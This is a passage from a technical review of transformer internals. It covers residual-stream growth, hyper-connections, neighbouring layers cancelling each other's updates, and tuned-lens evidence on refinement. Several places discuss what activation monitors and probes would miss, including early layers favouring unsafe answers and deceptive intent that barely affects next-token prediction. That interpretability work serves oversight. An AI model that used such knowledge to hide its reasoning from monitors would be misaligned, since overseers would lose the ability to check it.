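In the baseline, every update has length a, but the state still grows with depth because h_l has length √l a. The second layer's update is therefore as long as the state it joins, while the 32nd layer's is only 18% as long. According to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), the original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, which controls its scale but can weaken the gradients used in training. Pre-norm makes training easier but lets the state grow without bound.

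In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the states of ordinary tokens get about 4.5% longer at each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. This growth is exponential, so the updates have to get longer too. An update in the same direction as the state can produce this growth if it is 4.5% as long as the state, but an update at right angles to the state has to be √(1.045² − 1), or about 30%, as long.

As the state grows, vectors written by earlier layers remain in it but have less influence. Between layers 5 and 41, the state becomes almost five times longer (1.045³⁶), so after normalisation a sublayer at layer 41 receives a vector written at layer 5 at about a fifth of its original strength. Later layers must also write longer vectors to have the same effect. If their updates grow more slowly than the state, each one changes the stream less than the last. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix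 Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the Kimi team developed attention residuals because each layer's share of the state shrinks, which the team calls "dilution".

Updates are a smaller share of the state in deeper models. Gahtan and colleagues measured the average length of an update relative to the state and found 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, between 0.29 and 0.37 in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. If the update is at right angles to the old state, a share of 0.54 gives a cosine similarity of 0.84 between neighbouring layers, and a share of 0.18 gives 0.98. A very deep model can therefore look far more redundant from layer to layer simply because its computation is split into smaller steps.

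### Weakening the skip path

If addition causes the similarity, weakening it should make the layers less alike. Gahtan and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer model trained to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They multiplied the old state by a factor γ before each of the two additions in a layer, with γ = 1 giving the normal design.

| γ | Effective depth | CKA of adjacent layers | Validation loss |
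|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 0.52 | 3.35 |

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. A model that guesses from letter frequencies gets a loss of 3.35, so the two models with the weakest skip paths learned next to nothing. The normal model learned well at first, reaching 1.56, but had overfitted by the end of the run. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that carrying the state forward helps cause the similarity, and that avoiding it may conflict with stable training. They limit both claims to this small setup, with two or three runs per value.

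The second row fits that explanation less well than the paper suggests. The reduction of γ = 0.75, which Gahtan and colleagues call mild, applies 24 times through the model. Since 0.75²⁴ is about 0.001, the embedding ends at a thousandth of its original size unless later layers write it again. With orthogonal updates of equal size, the CKA between adjacent layers would settle at about 0.32, but the measured value was 0.95. Most of the similarity in this model must therefore come from layers writing along directions already present in the state, with addition contributing less.

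### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections change the skip path more thoroughly. The model keeps n parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as an ordinary residual stream and each starting as a copy of the embedding. With the streams as the rows of a table X, a sublayer F works as follows:

X′ = M X + wᵀ F(r X).

The n read weights in r combine the streams into one vector, which F processes as usual. The n write weights in w set how much of the output goes to each stream. The n × n matrix M mixes the old streams. The model computes all three from the current streams, so they can differ from token to token. With one stream and all weights equal to one, the equation reduces to the ordinary residual stream.

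The mixing makes the design unstable, because an early write passes through every later M. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the product of these matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces every M to have non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. A product of such matrices has the same property, so it can't lengthen a signal. In practice, an approximation in the computation leaves a maximum gain of about 1.6. With mHC, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary design and 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

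Because the constraint makes the columns of M sum to 1, mixing moves content between the four streams without changing their total. Apart from the approximation error, that total is still the sum of the embedding and every sublayer's output, with each output weighted by its write strength. The argument behind the baseline therefore applies to the total, with updates of unequal size, but not to a single stream, which can gain or lose content through mixing.

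### Do models use the extra streams?

In small models, one stream tends to dominate. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that the sublayers of four-stream models read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly back to it. That stream also grew longest and held most of the features that a sparse dictionary recovered. After the first layers, M stayed close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. The researchers then trained models with M fixed to the identity except at every sixth layer. On held-out text from the training source, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and raised it from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different collection of web text, the large model's perplexity was clearly worse, rising from 50.95 to 55.15.

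Alimaskina and colleagues suspect that the imbalance arises because the streams start as identical copies. A small early advantage can then grow, because the stream that receives more writes becomes longer and contributes more to the next read. Multiplying each copy by its own learned factors at the start reduced the imbalance and lowered perplexity, in one large model from 24.61 to 22.78.

The collapse does not occur in DeepSeek V4-Flash, the largest model anyone has examined in this way. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, and Sebastian Raschka notes that it and V4-Pro both use four streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical sublayer in V4-Flash used about two of the four streams, but the favoured ones changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reads in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3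 in the second. From layer 1 onwards, the average cosine between two streams at the same depth was about 0.40, so the streams were far from copies of one another.

Zhao and colleagues also intervened in the trained model:

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41% |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average over tokens | 0.2% |
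| Each sublayer writes to its three strongest streams only | 2.7% |
| Each sublayer writes to its two strongest streams only | 14% |

In the second half, then, each stream is close to an ordinary residual stream with its own write weights, so the additive baseline should again roughly hold for each. The early mixing matters a lot, but nearly the same mixing works for every token.

The last row shows that a general measure can understate a specific loss. When the sublayers could write to only two streams, perplexity rose by 14% and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not change. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 58%.

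*Ablate and Rescue* tested directly whether similar streams can substitute for each other. Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a given layer, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They then restored one of the two and measured how much of the shift this undid, averaged over layers. Streams 0 and 2 had looked similar under CKA, and so had streams 1 and 3. In the first pair, restoring either stream undid most of the shift (81% and 75%). In the second, restoring stream 3 undid 82%, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

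The model was weak, passing a basic knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, and zeroing two streams puts any model in a state that doesn't occur in training. The percentages may not transfer to larger models, but the asymmetry shows that a high CKA between two streams doesn't make them interchangeable.

*TPHC* (2026) reports that mHC hardly benefits from more than four streams, partly because each sublayer writes the same output to every stream, varying only its strength. Sending different mixtures of partial outputs to different streams lowered the loss of a 1.1-billion-parameter model by 0.7% to 1.0%.

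### Other learned skip paths in recent models

Some of the newest large models keep the parallel streams and drop the mixing. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four streams and no mixing matrix. Sebastian Raschka's *Gated Residuals* describes how one learned module compresses the streams into a single input for each sublayer, and a second adds the sublayer's output back with a separate learned gate for each stream. Tencent's Hy4-preview also has four streams and fixes the mixing to the identity, according to Zhao and colleagues. Without mixing, each stream is a running sum again, so most of its similarity from layer to layer should return.

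Attention residuals depart further from addition. González-Martínez and colleagues give the input to layer l as a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs,

a_l = Σ_i α_(l,i) v_i.

The weights α_(l,i) are positive and sum to 1. Each depends on how well the normalised output v_i matches a query vector learned by layer l. If the outputs are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the inputs to two layers depends only on how much their weights overlap. Uniform weights again give √(l/m) when the two layers draw on l and m outputs. Two layers that draw on completely different outputs have a cosine of 0, even if they are neighbours. High similarity between layers would then be learned and no longer a by-product of the architecture.

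The large models keep some of the addition to save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that groups its layers in fours. Outputs add up as usual within a group, and each sublayer selects from the totals of earlier groups and the running total of its own. Running totals within a group are therefore likely to be highly similar, as usual, but those from different groups may not be.

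Whether layers attend to states or updates also affects how well these designs work. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found that when layers attend to accumulated states, the states are highly redundant, so attention has little basis for favouring one over another. When layers attended to each sublayer's update instead, the largest attention weight rose to about 0.6, and perplexity improved by 1.7% to 8.2% in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues describe the updates as structurally diverse. However, Gahtan and colleagues measured CKA values of 0.60 to 0.85 between neighbouring updates, which suggests that they still have a good deal in common, though CKA cannot distinguish repeating the previous layer's update from reversing it.

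## What each layer adds and what the next one removes

Neighbouring states are similar partly because each one contains the one before it. Updates have no terms in common, so comparing them shows more clearly what the layers themselves do. In several widely used model families, each layer's update partly cancels the previous one.

### What the cosine between two updates means

Take the updates f_l and f_(l+1) that two successive layers write at the same token. If their cosine is positive, the second layer repeats part of what the first one wrote. If it is zero, the second layer writes at right angles and leaves the first update as it was. If it is negative, the second layer removes part of the first update. Projecting the sum of the two updates onto the first gives the share that survives along its own direction:

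(f_l + f_(l+1))·f_l / ‖f_l‖² = 1 + cos(f_l, f_(l+1)) × ‖f_(l+1)‖ / ‖f_l‖.

If two layers' updates have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first, leaving 0.8 of it. The cancelling component makes up only 4% of the second update's squared length (0.2² = 0.04). The other 96% is at right angles to the first update and may be new content.

An overall loss of a fifth can happen in very different ways. In the three-layer example, f_1 = (1, 2) and f_2 = (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, so 40% of f_1 survives along its own direction. But layer 2 repeated the first number and erased the second, which was the cue. Similarly, a cosine of −0.2 could mean that every part of an update shrinks by a fifth, which a probe could handle, or that some parts disappear while others survive or grow, in which case a probe could not recover the missing parts.

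Csordás and colleagues instead measured the cosine similarity between each update and the whole state it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The similarity was mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, which they interpret as erasing. Near the middle it switched sharply to positive, so the later layers strengthen what is already there. They note that this measure misses any new feature a layer writes while it erases or strengthens an old one.

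### The layer correction study

For every pair of layers, Patrawala and colleagues averaged the cosine between the two layers' updates over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Values for individual pairs were typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively correlated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

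The cosines between neighbours across individual tokens and layers have two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. The dip between them is near −0.1, so Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine of −0.1 or below as a correction.

Cosines between random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. Real updates are less spread out, with 500 to 800 directions holding 80% of their variance, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers' updates at different tokens. These cosines averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.1 three standard deviations away. The opposition therefore appears only when both layers update the same token.

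Training produces the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training. The opposition appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about 0.5 trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread. It developed in the same way in two OLMo 2 models. Normalising each sublayer's input is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the pattern also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which arrange normalisation differently.

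The number of corrections also depends on the token. In 79,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 writing prompts, a newline averaged 12.4 corrections across the model's 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Counts were high for numbers, dates and punctuation and low for ordinary English words, and the token that opens every text had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens need more correction when their meaning depends on context. Consistent with this, tokens in long documents had about one more correction for each additional 1,000 tokens of context. The ranking of tokens is weaker evidence, because "Jul" and "Today", both near the top, probably come from a fixed header. Each occurs exactly once per prompt and has the same count every time.

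To test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's update, the researchers varied the strength of that update in the layer's input, from removing it to doubling it. The layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the update's strength. When they removed the update, the cosine between the two layers' updates became positive, most strongly in the early layers, because the next layer then wrote part of the missing content itself. This resembles the self-repair that researchers see after removing components. The experiment shows that the next layer opposes the previous update in response to it, rather than writing a fixed output that happens to point the other way.

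The last experiment looked for the directions that a layer corrects. Adding a small change Δ to a layer's input changes the layer's update by about JΔ, where J is the layer's Jacobian matrix. Whether this response opposes Δ depends only on the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2. Each eigenvalue of the symmetric part gives the response along the direction of its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes a change in that direction completely, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again.

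Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases in which neighbouring updates opposed each other, and in each case chose the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier update was largest. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0. The researchers conclude that the next layer removes some directions and reinforces others, which uniform shrinking could not produce. However, the chosen directions account for only a little over 15% of the earlier update's variance.

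### Does the next layer reject wrong features?

Patrawala and colleagues explain these results with a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". The researchers measured the opposed cosines, their growth in training and the response to scaling, but they state that they did not test this interpretation.

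Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, did test it, first by asking what the next layer's MLP would write if the previous update were missing from its input. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP still writes along that update's direction, by 0.28 of its length. With the update present, it writes 0.50 less, which leaves −0.22. They call this reduction "damping". The net cancellation is therefore the difference between two larger effects, repetition and damping. As OLMo-1B trained, damping grew from almost nothing to 0.30 while repetition stayed roughly constant, and the cosine turned negative.

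If the next layer rejects wrong content, it should damp the real update much more than a vector without that content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the update with other vectors of the same length and ran the layer again. To keep a few dominant directions from deciding the result, they left out the five coordinates with the largest updates and subtracted each layer's average update. In the six models with clear cancellation, it splits as follows:

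| Source of the cancellation | Share |
|---|---|
| Damping that any random direction receives | 55–70% |
| Extra damping of directions in which the previous layer usually writes | 26–41% |
| Damping specific to the token's own update | −2–12% |

In three models with weak cancellation, random directions accounted for only 40% to 50% of the cancellation. That met a criterion the researchers had set in advance for abandoning their claim that the cancellation is mostly unspecific. But even in these models, the next layer damped random draws from the previous layer's usual updates more than it damped the token's own update, so rejection of that token's content does not explain the rest. When the researchers included the coordinates and averages they had excluded, as the original study did, the result for random directions held in five of the six clear cases and the result for usual directions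 held in four.

In a second test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan labelled each neuron's contribution to the update as harmful if it raised the model's prediction error and helpful if it lowered it. In seven models, the next MLP damped harmful contributions at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate of helpful ones. As a check, they simulated a mechanism that removed a quarter of the strongest harmful contributions, and the test detected it in every model.

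These results also weaken the other evidence for selection. Tokens with digits or without letters show more cancellation than words, but the share specific to their own content is about the same. The two clusters of eigenvalues also appear when the researchers analyse another token's update, although the upper cluster is smaller. The restriction to neighbouring layers also seems to be weaker evidence, since an MLP damps an update from two layers back at 90% to 95% of the rate for the previous layer's update. The cosine between updates two layers apart is still close to zero because repetition and damping roughly balance.

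MLPs may still be rejecting some of what they erase. Putting back what an MLP had erased harmed the model's predictions 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding an equally long vector from another document. This could be because the erased content was wrong or because later layers had adapted to its absence, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

### Where the damping comes from

Most recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron writes

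φ(g·z) (u·z) d,

where z is the normalised input, g, u and d are learned vectors, and φ is a smooth function such as SiLU or GELU. The gate is closed when g·z is negative. A closed gate should ideally pass nothing, but SiLU and GELU dip slightly below zero there, to −0.28 and −0.17 at the lowest. If φ is −0.2 and the neuron reads a value of 1 along u, it writes −0.2 times d. When d points in roughly the same direction as u, the neuron subtracts a little of what it has just read.

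Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, so these small subtractions add up. In all ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, closed neurons of this kind accounted for at least 71% of the damping. In some models their share exceeded 100%, because other neurons had the opposite effect.

Setting the negative values to zero in one MLP raised the cosine from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B and from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for another 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative values. This raised its cosine to +0.02 but made it somewhat worse at predicting text. Two control models that lost as much accuracy in other ways still had cosines of about −0.17 and −0.22, so the loss of accuracy does not explain the change.

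Cancellation can also come from sources other than closed gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained four small models from scratch without the negative values, and one still developed some cancellation. In a public pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the model without negative values came closer to cancelling than the model with them. In models without gates, such as GPT-2, the damping comes from active neurons whose output opposes their input.

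General damping harms a monitor less than rejection does. If a layer shrinks everything along a direction by the same factor, the signal and the scatter around it shrink together, so a probe trained at that layer loses no accuracy. But the signal becomes weaker relative to whatever later layers write along the same direction.

The cosine can also make this fading look slower than it is. A layer's repetition, meaning what it would have written anyway, is the same with or without a cue, so only the damping affects the difference between the two cases. If the MLPs in Llama-3.2-1B damped a cue as much as they damp a whole update, the cue would lose about half its strength at each layer, although a cosine of −0.22 suggests a loss of about a fifth. After eight such layers, 0.4% would be left. Signals that persist must therefore lie along directions that the layers spare, reinforce or write again.

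### How updates can be both similar and opposed

In their work on effective depth, Gahtan and colleagues found a CKA of 0.81 between neighbouring updates in Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the layer correction study. Such high similarity seems to contradict the evidence that the updates oppose each other. Neither study computed both scores on the same updates, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

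CKA ignores sign, but that alone can't explain the gap. If two layers' updates have the same covariance and a correlation of −0.2 in every direction, their CKA is 0.04. For their CKA to be 0.81, the correlation would have to be 0.9 or −0.9.

Rotation could close the gap, because CKA ignores it too. Suppose the second layer's update is the first layer's update with each pair of coordinates rotated by 101.5 degrees. The cosine between the two updates is then −0.2 at every token, and their CKA is 1.

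Averaging over tokens could produce the same result without any rotation. Gahtan and colleagues averaged over passages of up to 512 tokens before computing CKA, while Patrawala and colleagues took the cosine at each token and averaged afterwards. Suppose 10% of an update's squared length comes from a part that all tokens in a passage share, such as its topic, and 90% from a part that varies independently from token to token. The second layer repeats the shared part exactly and partly cancels the varying part, with a correlation of −1/3. At a single token, the expected cosine is

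0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.2.

Averaging over 512 tokens leaves the shared part intact and divides the squared length of the varying part by 512. The correlation between the averaged updates becomes

(0.1 − 0.3/512) / (0.1 + 0.9/512) = 0.98,

and the CKA, its square, is about 0.95. If the second layer instead reversed the shared part, and the varying part had a correlation of −1/9, the cosine at a single token would again be −0.2 and the CKA would be about 0.97.

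The high CKA is therefore compatible with layers opposing each other at individual tokens, and it doesn't show whether they repeat or reverse what a passage's tokens share. A mixture of the two explanations is plausible, because the next MLP both repeats and damps. Computing both scores on the same updates, before and after averaging, would show how much each explanation contributes.

### Features that do not last

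If a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote, a feature found at one layer need not exist at the next. The clearest example comes from a very small four-layer transformer. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) used the same projection as above to measure how much of one first-layer attention head's output remained in the residual stream. Almost all of it remained through the second layer. The third layer's attention sublayer then reduced it to 12%, with six of its eight heads writing in the opposite direction.

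When Janiak and colleagues stopped those heads from reading the first head's output, 91% of that output remained, so the heads remove it in response to reading it. The study covers only one head in one model. That head's apparent effect on the prediction hardly changed when the researchers gave it unrelated text, so the erased vector may have carried little information about the text.

Content can also stay in the stream after the model stops needing it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small two-layer models that sort numbers. In twelve of them, the first attention output feeds the first MLP, and deleting that output from the stream afterward does not affect the answer, though a probe could still find it if it were left in.

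Some content is short-lived in larger models too. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) examined 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that their middle layers can favour a wrong, often unsafe, answer before late layers correct it. A monitor that reads only the middle layers would report a preference that the model does not act on, while one that reads only the late layers would miss it.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched sparse autoencoder latents between neighbouring layers and compared automatically generated descriptions of what they respond to. The descriptions had a similarity of 0.68 for pairs that kept their direction and 0.16 for pairs that did not. The most persistent latents were mainly for single tokens, such as the name "Scott". A latent without a good match may still represent information that is present in the next layer,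 because that layer's autoencoder can divide the same information among its latents differently.

Patrawala and colleagues argue that short-lived content explains a known weakness of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on one layer cannot tell which features the next layer will remove, so some latents should respond to content that the model soon discards. They cite earlier work in which a language model judged more than half of the active latents to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. They also suggest that transcoders have an advantage here, because a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input and can therefore represent a correction as a response to that input. Both explanations depend on propose-and-reject, and the researchers did not test either one.

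The third claim by Patrawala and colleagues concerns steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the state to change the model's behaviour. Effective steering can require up to ten times the latent's highest natural activation, and they suggest this is because the added vector has to overcome the next layer's correction. One layer's correction is too small to explain a tenfold increase. Making up for a loss of a fifth takes 1.25 times the strength, and making up for a loss of half takes twice. A tenfold increase would require 90% removal, which takes between three and four layers that each remove half. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's own steering test didn't settle the question.

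## Whether layers refine one prediction or build on each other

Each layer could refine a shared estimate of the next token, or it could compute something that later layers need as input. If the layers refine one estimate, neighbouring states hold versions of it, and merging them should lose little. But if they build on each other, a result may exist at only a few layers, and a monitor that merges many layers could miss it.

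### Does each update lower the loss?

Researchers call the first idea iterative inference. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2017), Greff and colleagues proposed that groups of successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues found a way to measure this in image classifiers.

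Let loss(h) be the loss that the network would have if its output layer read the state h directly. The gradient g of this loss at h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small update f, loss(h + f) is approximately loss(h) + f·g. Applying this to every layer after layer l gives

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + f_(l+1)·g_l + f_(l+2)·g_(l+1) + ... + f_L·g_(L−1),

where g_k is the gradient at h_k. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point downhill, meaning that their cosine with the gradient is negative. But training only needs the whole sum to be low, and a single layer could still go uphill if later layers made up for it. Whether every layer points downhill is therefore a question for measurement.

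In the image classifiers, the cosine was negative at every layer and most negative at the later ones. In two of the four architectures, the first few updates were large, up to twice as long as the state they were added to, and removing them ruined the classifier. The approximation above holds only for small updates, so it is of little use for these layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early layers mostly learn new representations and later layers mostly refine them. The last layers mainly corrected predictions on images that the network was already close to classifying correctly.

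*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. The cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. Its magnitude was small, never above 0.05, but far beyond chance, since only 5% of random vector pairs of the same dimension had a cosine below −0.0006.

Updates therefore tend to lower the loss. However, a cosine of −0.05 means only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient (0.05² = 0.0025). The rest is at right angles to the gradient and could hold intermediate results for later layers, among other things.

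### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A more direct way to see refinement is to read a prediction from an unfinished state. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state:

LogitLens(h_l) = W·Norm(h_l).

Using the logit lens amounts to setting all later updates to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer, but in other models the method works badly. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and found 4 to 5 bits in most layers.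 The KL divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared was only 0.0068 bits.

One reason is that later updates do not average to zero. If later layers add much the same vector to every state, the output layer expects that vector and gives poor results without it. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

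TunedLens_l(h_l) = W·Norm(A_l h_l + b_l).

Belrose and colleagues trained A_l and b_l to match the model's final prediction while keeping the model frozen. This training therefore does not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model does not use. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the lens's predictions were much less biased and got closer to the final output with each layer.

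They also checked whether the lens uses the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, they erased directions one at a time and compared the effect on the lens with the effect on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that strongly affected the lens also affected the model, but even the directions that least affected the lens had a measurable effect on the model.

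### Why an early prediction does not make later layers idle

A lens always returns a prediction, even from a state that contains almost no information about the context. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia 6.9B. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions. Without context, the best available prediction is a common word, so later layers still have most of the computation to do.

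How early the final prediction appears depends heavily on the token. When the final prediction was a word such as "the", it first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns and verbs. When Pythia recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

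Later layers can also do a different job from earlier ones. In multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens. They took a state from Pythia while it was classifying a review as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one, because the earlier layers had already fixed the set of answers that the later layers chose from.

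Later predictions aren't always better. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models sequences from an artificial random process whose correct probabilities were known. The tuned lens's predictions were closest to those probabilities at early to middle layers and moved slightly away at later ones. The paper suggests that patterns learned from ordinary text may take over in the later layers. Belrose and colleagues saw a larger effect when they put wrong answers in a prompt's worked examples. In three models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last one.

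A lens also shows only what affects the next-token prediction. A state may hold information useful for predicting later tokens, or a property such as deceptive intent that hardly affects the next one. Converging predictions are therefore poor evidence that the states have stopped changing in ways that matter to a monitor.

### Three accounts of what depth does

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the question into three accounts. Under composition, later layers use the results of earlier ones to compute something new. Under smooth motion, the layers carry the state along a smooth path in small steps, much as a computer approximates a continuous movement. Under averaging, many similar layers each make a noisy attempt at the same change, and their errors partly cancel. (Veit and colleagues had earlier described image networks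 as ensembles of shallow networks.)

Both smooth motion and averaging count as refinement, but they predict different things:

| | Composition | Smooth motion | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring updates | No fixed relation | Nearly parallel | Nearly unrelated |
| Effect of adding layers | New results on top of the old ones | The same path in smaller steps | More attempts, each with less weight |
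| Simple inputs | Need fewer layers | Use all layers | Use all layers |
| Loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | Typically 1/L³ | Typically 1/L |

The last row follows from how errors add up. Under averaging, each of L layers makes 1/L of the full change, with an error proportional to 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near the best possible output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L. Under smooth motion, the error of each step is proportional to 1/L², because the path bends less over a shorter step. The total error is then √L × 1/L² = L^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/L³. If the step errors all point in the same direction, the loss falls only as 1/L².

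### Where later layers stop building on earlier ones

The most detailed evidence for refinement comes from Csordás and colleagues, who studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. They first divided the length of each update by the length of the state it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention, and it came at the point where the updates switch from opposing the state to reinforcing it.

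States grow with depth, so addition alone would produce part of the fall in the ratio. Experiments that skip a layer are more informative. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again without one layer, and measured the fractional change in each later layer's update. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, to catch layers that matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later updates strongly, and much more than skipping one in the second half did.

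The late layers were about as important for the output as the early ones. Removing a late layer changed the predicted probabilities considerably, even though it had little effect on the layers above it. The late layers therefore contribute to the current prediction mostly independently of one another, which does not make them redundant.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The architecture explains part of this decline, because skipping a layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer has no layers above it, so skipping it cannot affect later tokens. But a layer just past the middle of this 80-layer model still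 has more than 30 layers above it, so the architecture alone doesn't explain a sharp drop there.

The logit lens results were consistent with the skipping experiments. At about the same depth, the lens's predictions began to move quickly towards the final ones, and its five most likely tokens began to match the model's. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information and the second half adjusts the next-token probabilities.

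Qwen 3 32B was an exception, so the middle is not a boundary in every model. Its early layers hardly built on what other early layers had computed at previous tokens. Around layer 40, the model began integrating information from earlier tokens, and from then on all the previous layers seemed to matter.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If layers build on each other, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. If the answer changed, the model still needed information from that token at that layer. In arithmetic problems, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards, whichever step it belonged to. The pattern was less clear in a two-hop question, where the answer to one question is needed to answer the next.

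They also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of hops in factual questions, but they used only 20 examples for each level.

Their last test compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. If layers built on each other, layer 10 of the small model should have matched layer 10 of the large one, and the large model's top layers should have matched nothing. The larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers.

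As with the other similarity scores, a small but important new result would barely change the prediction error. The test also covers only one pair of models.

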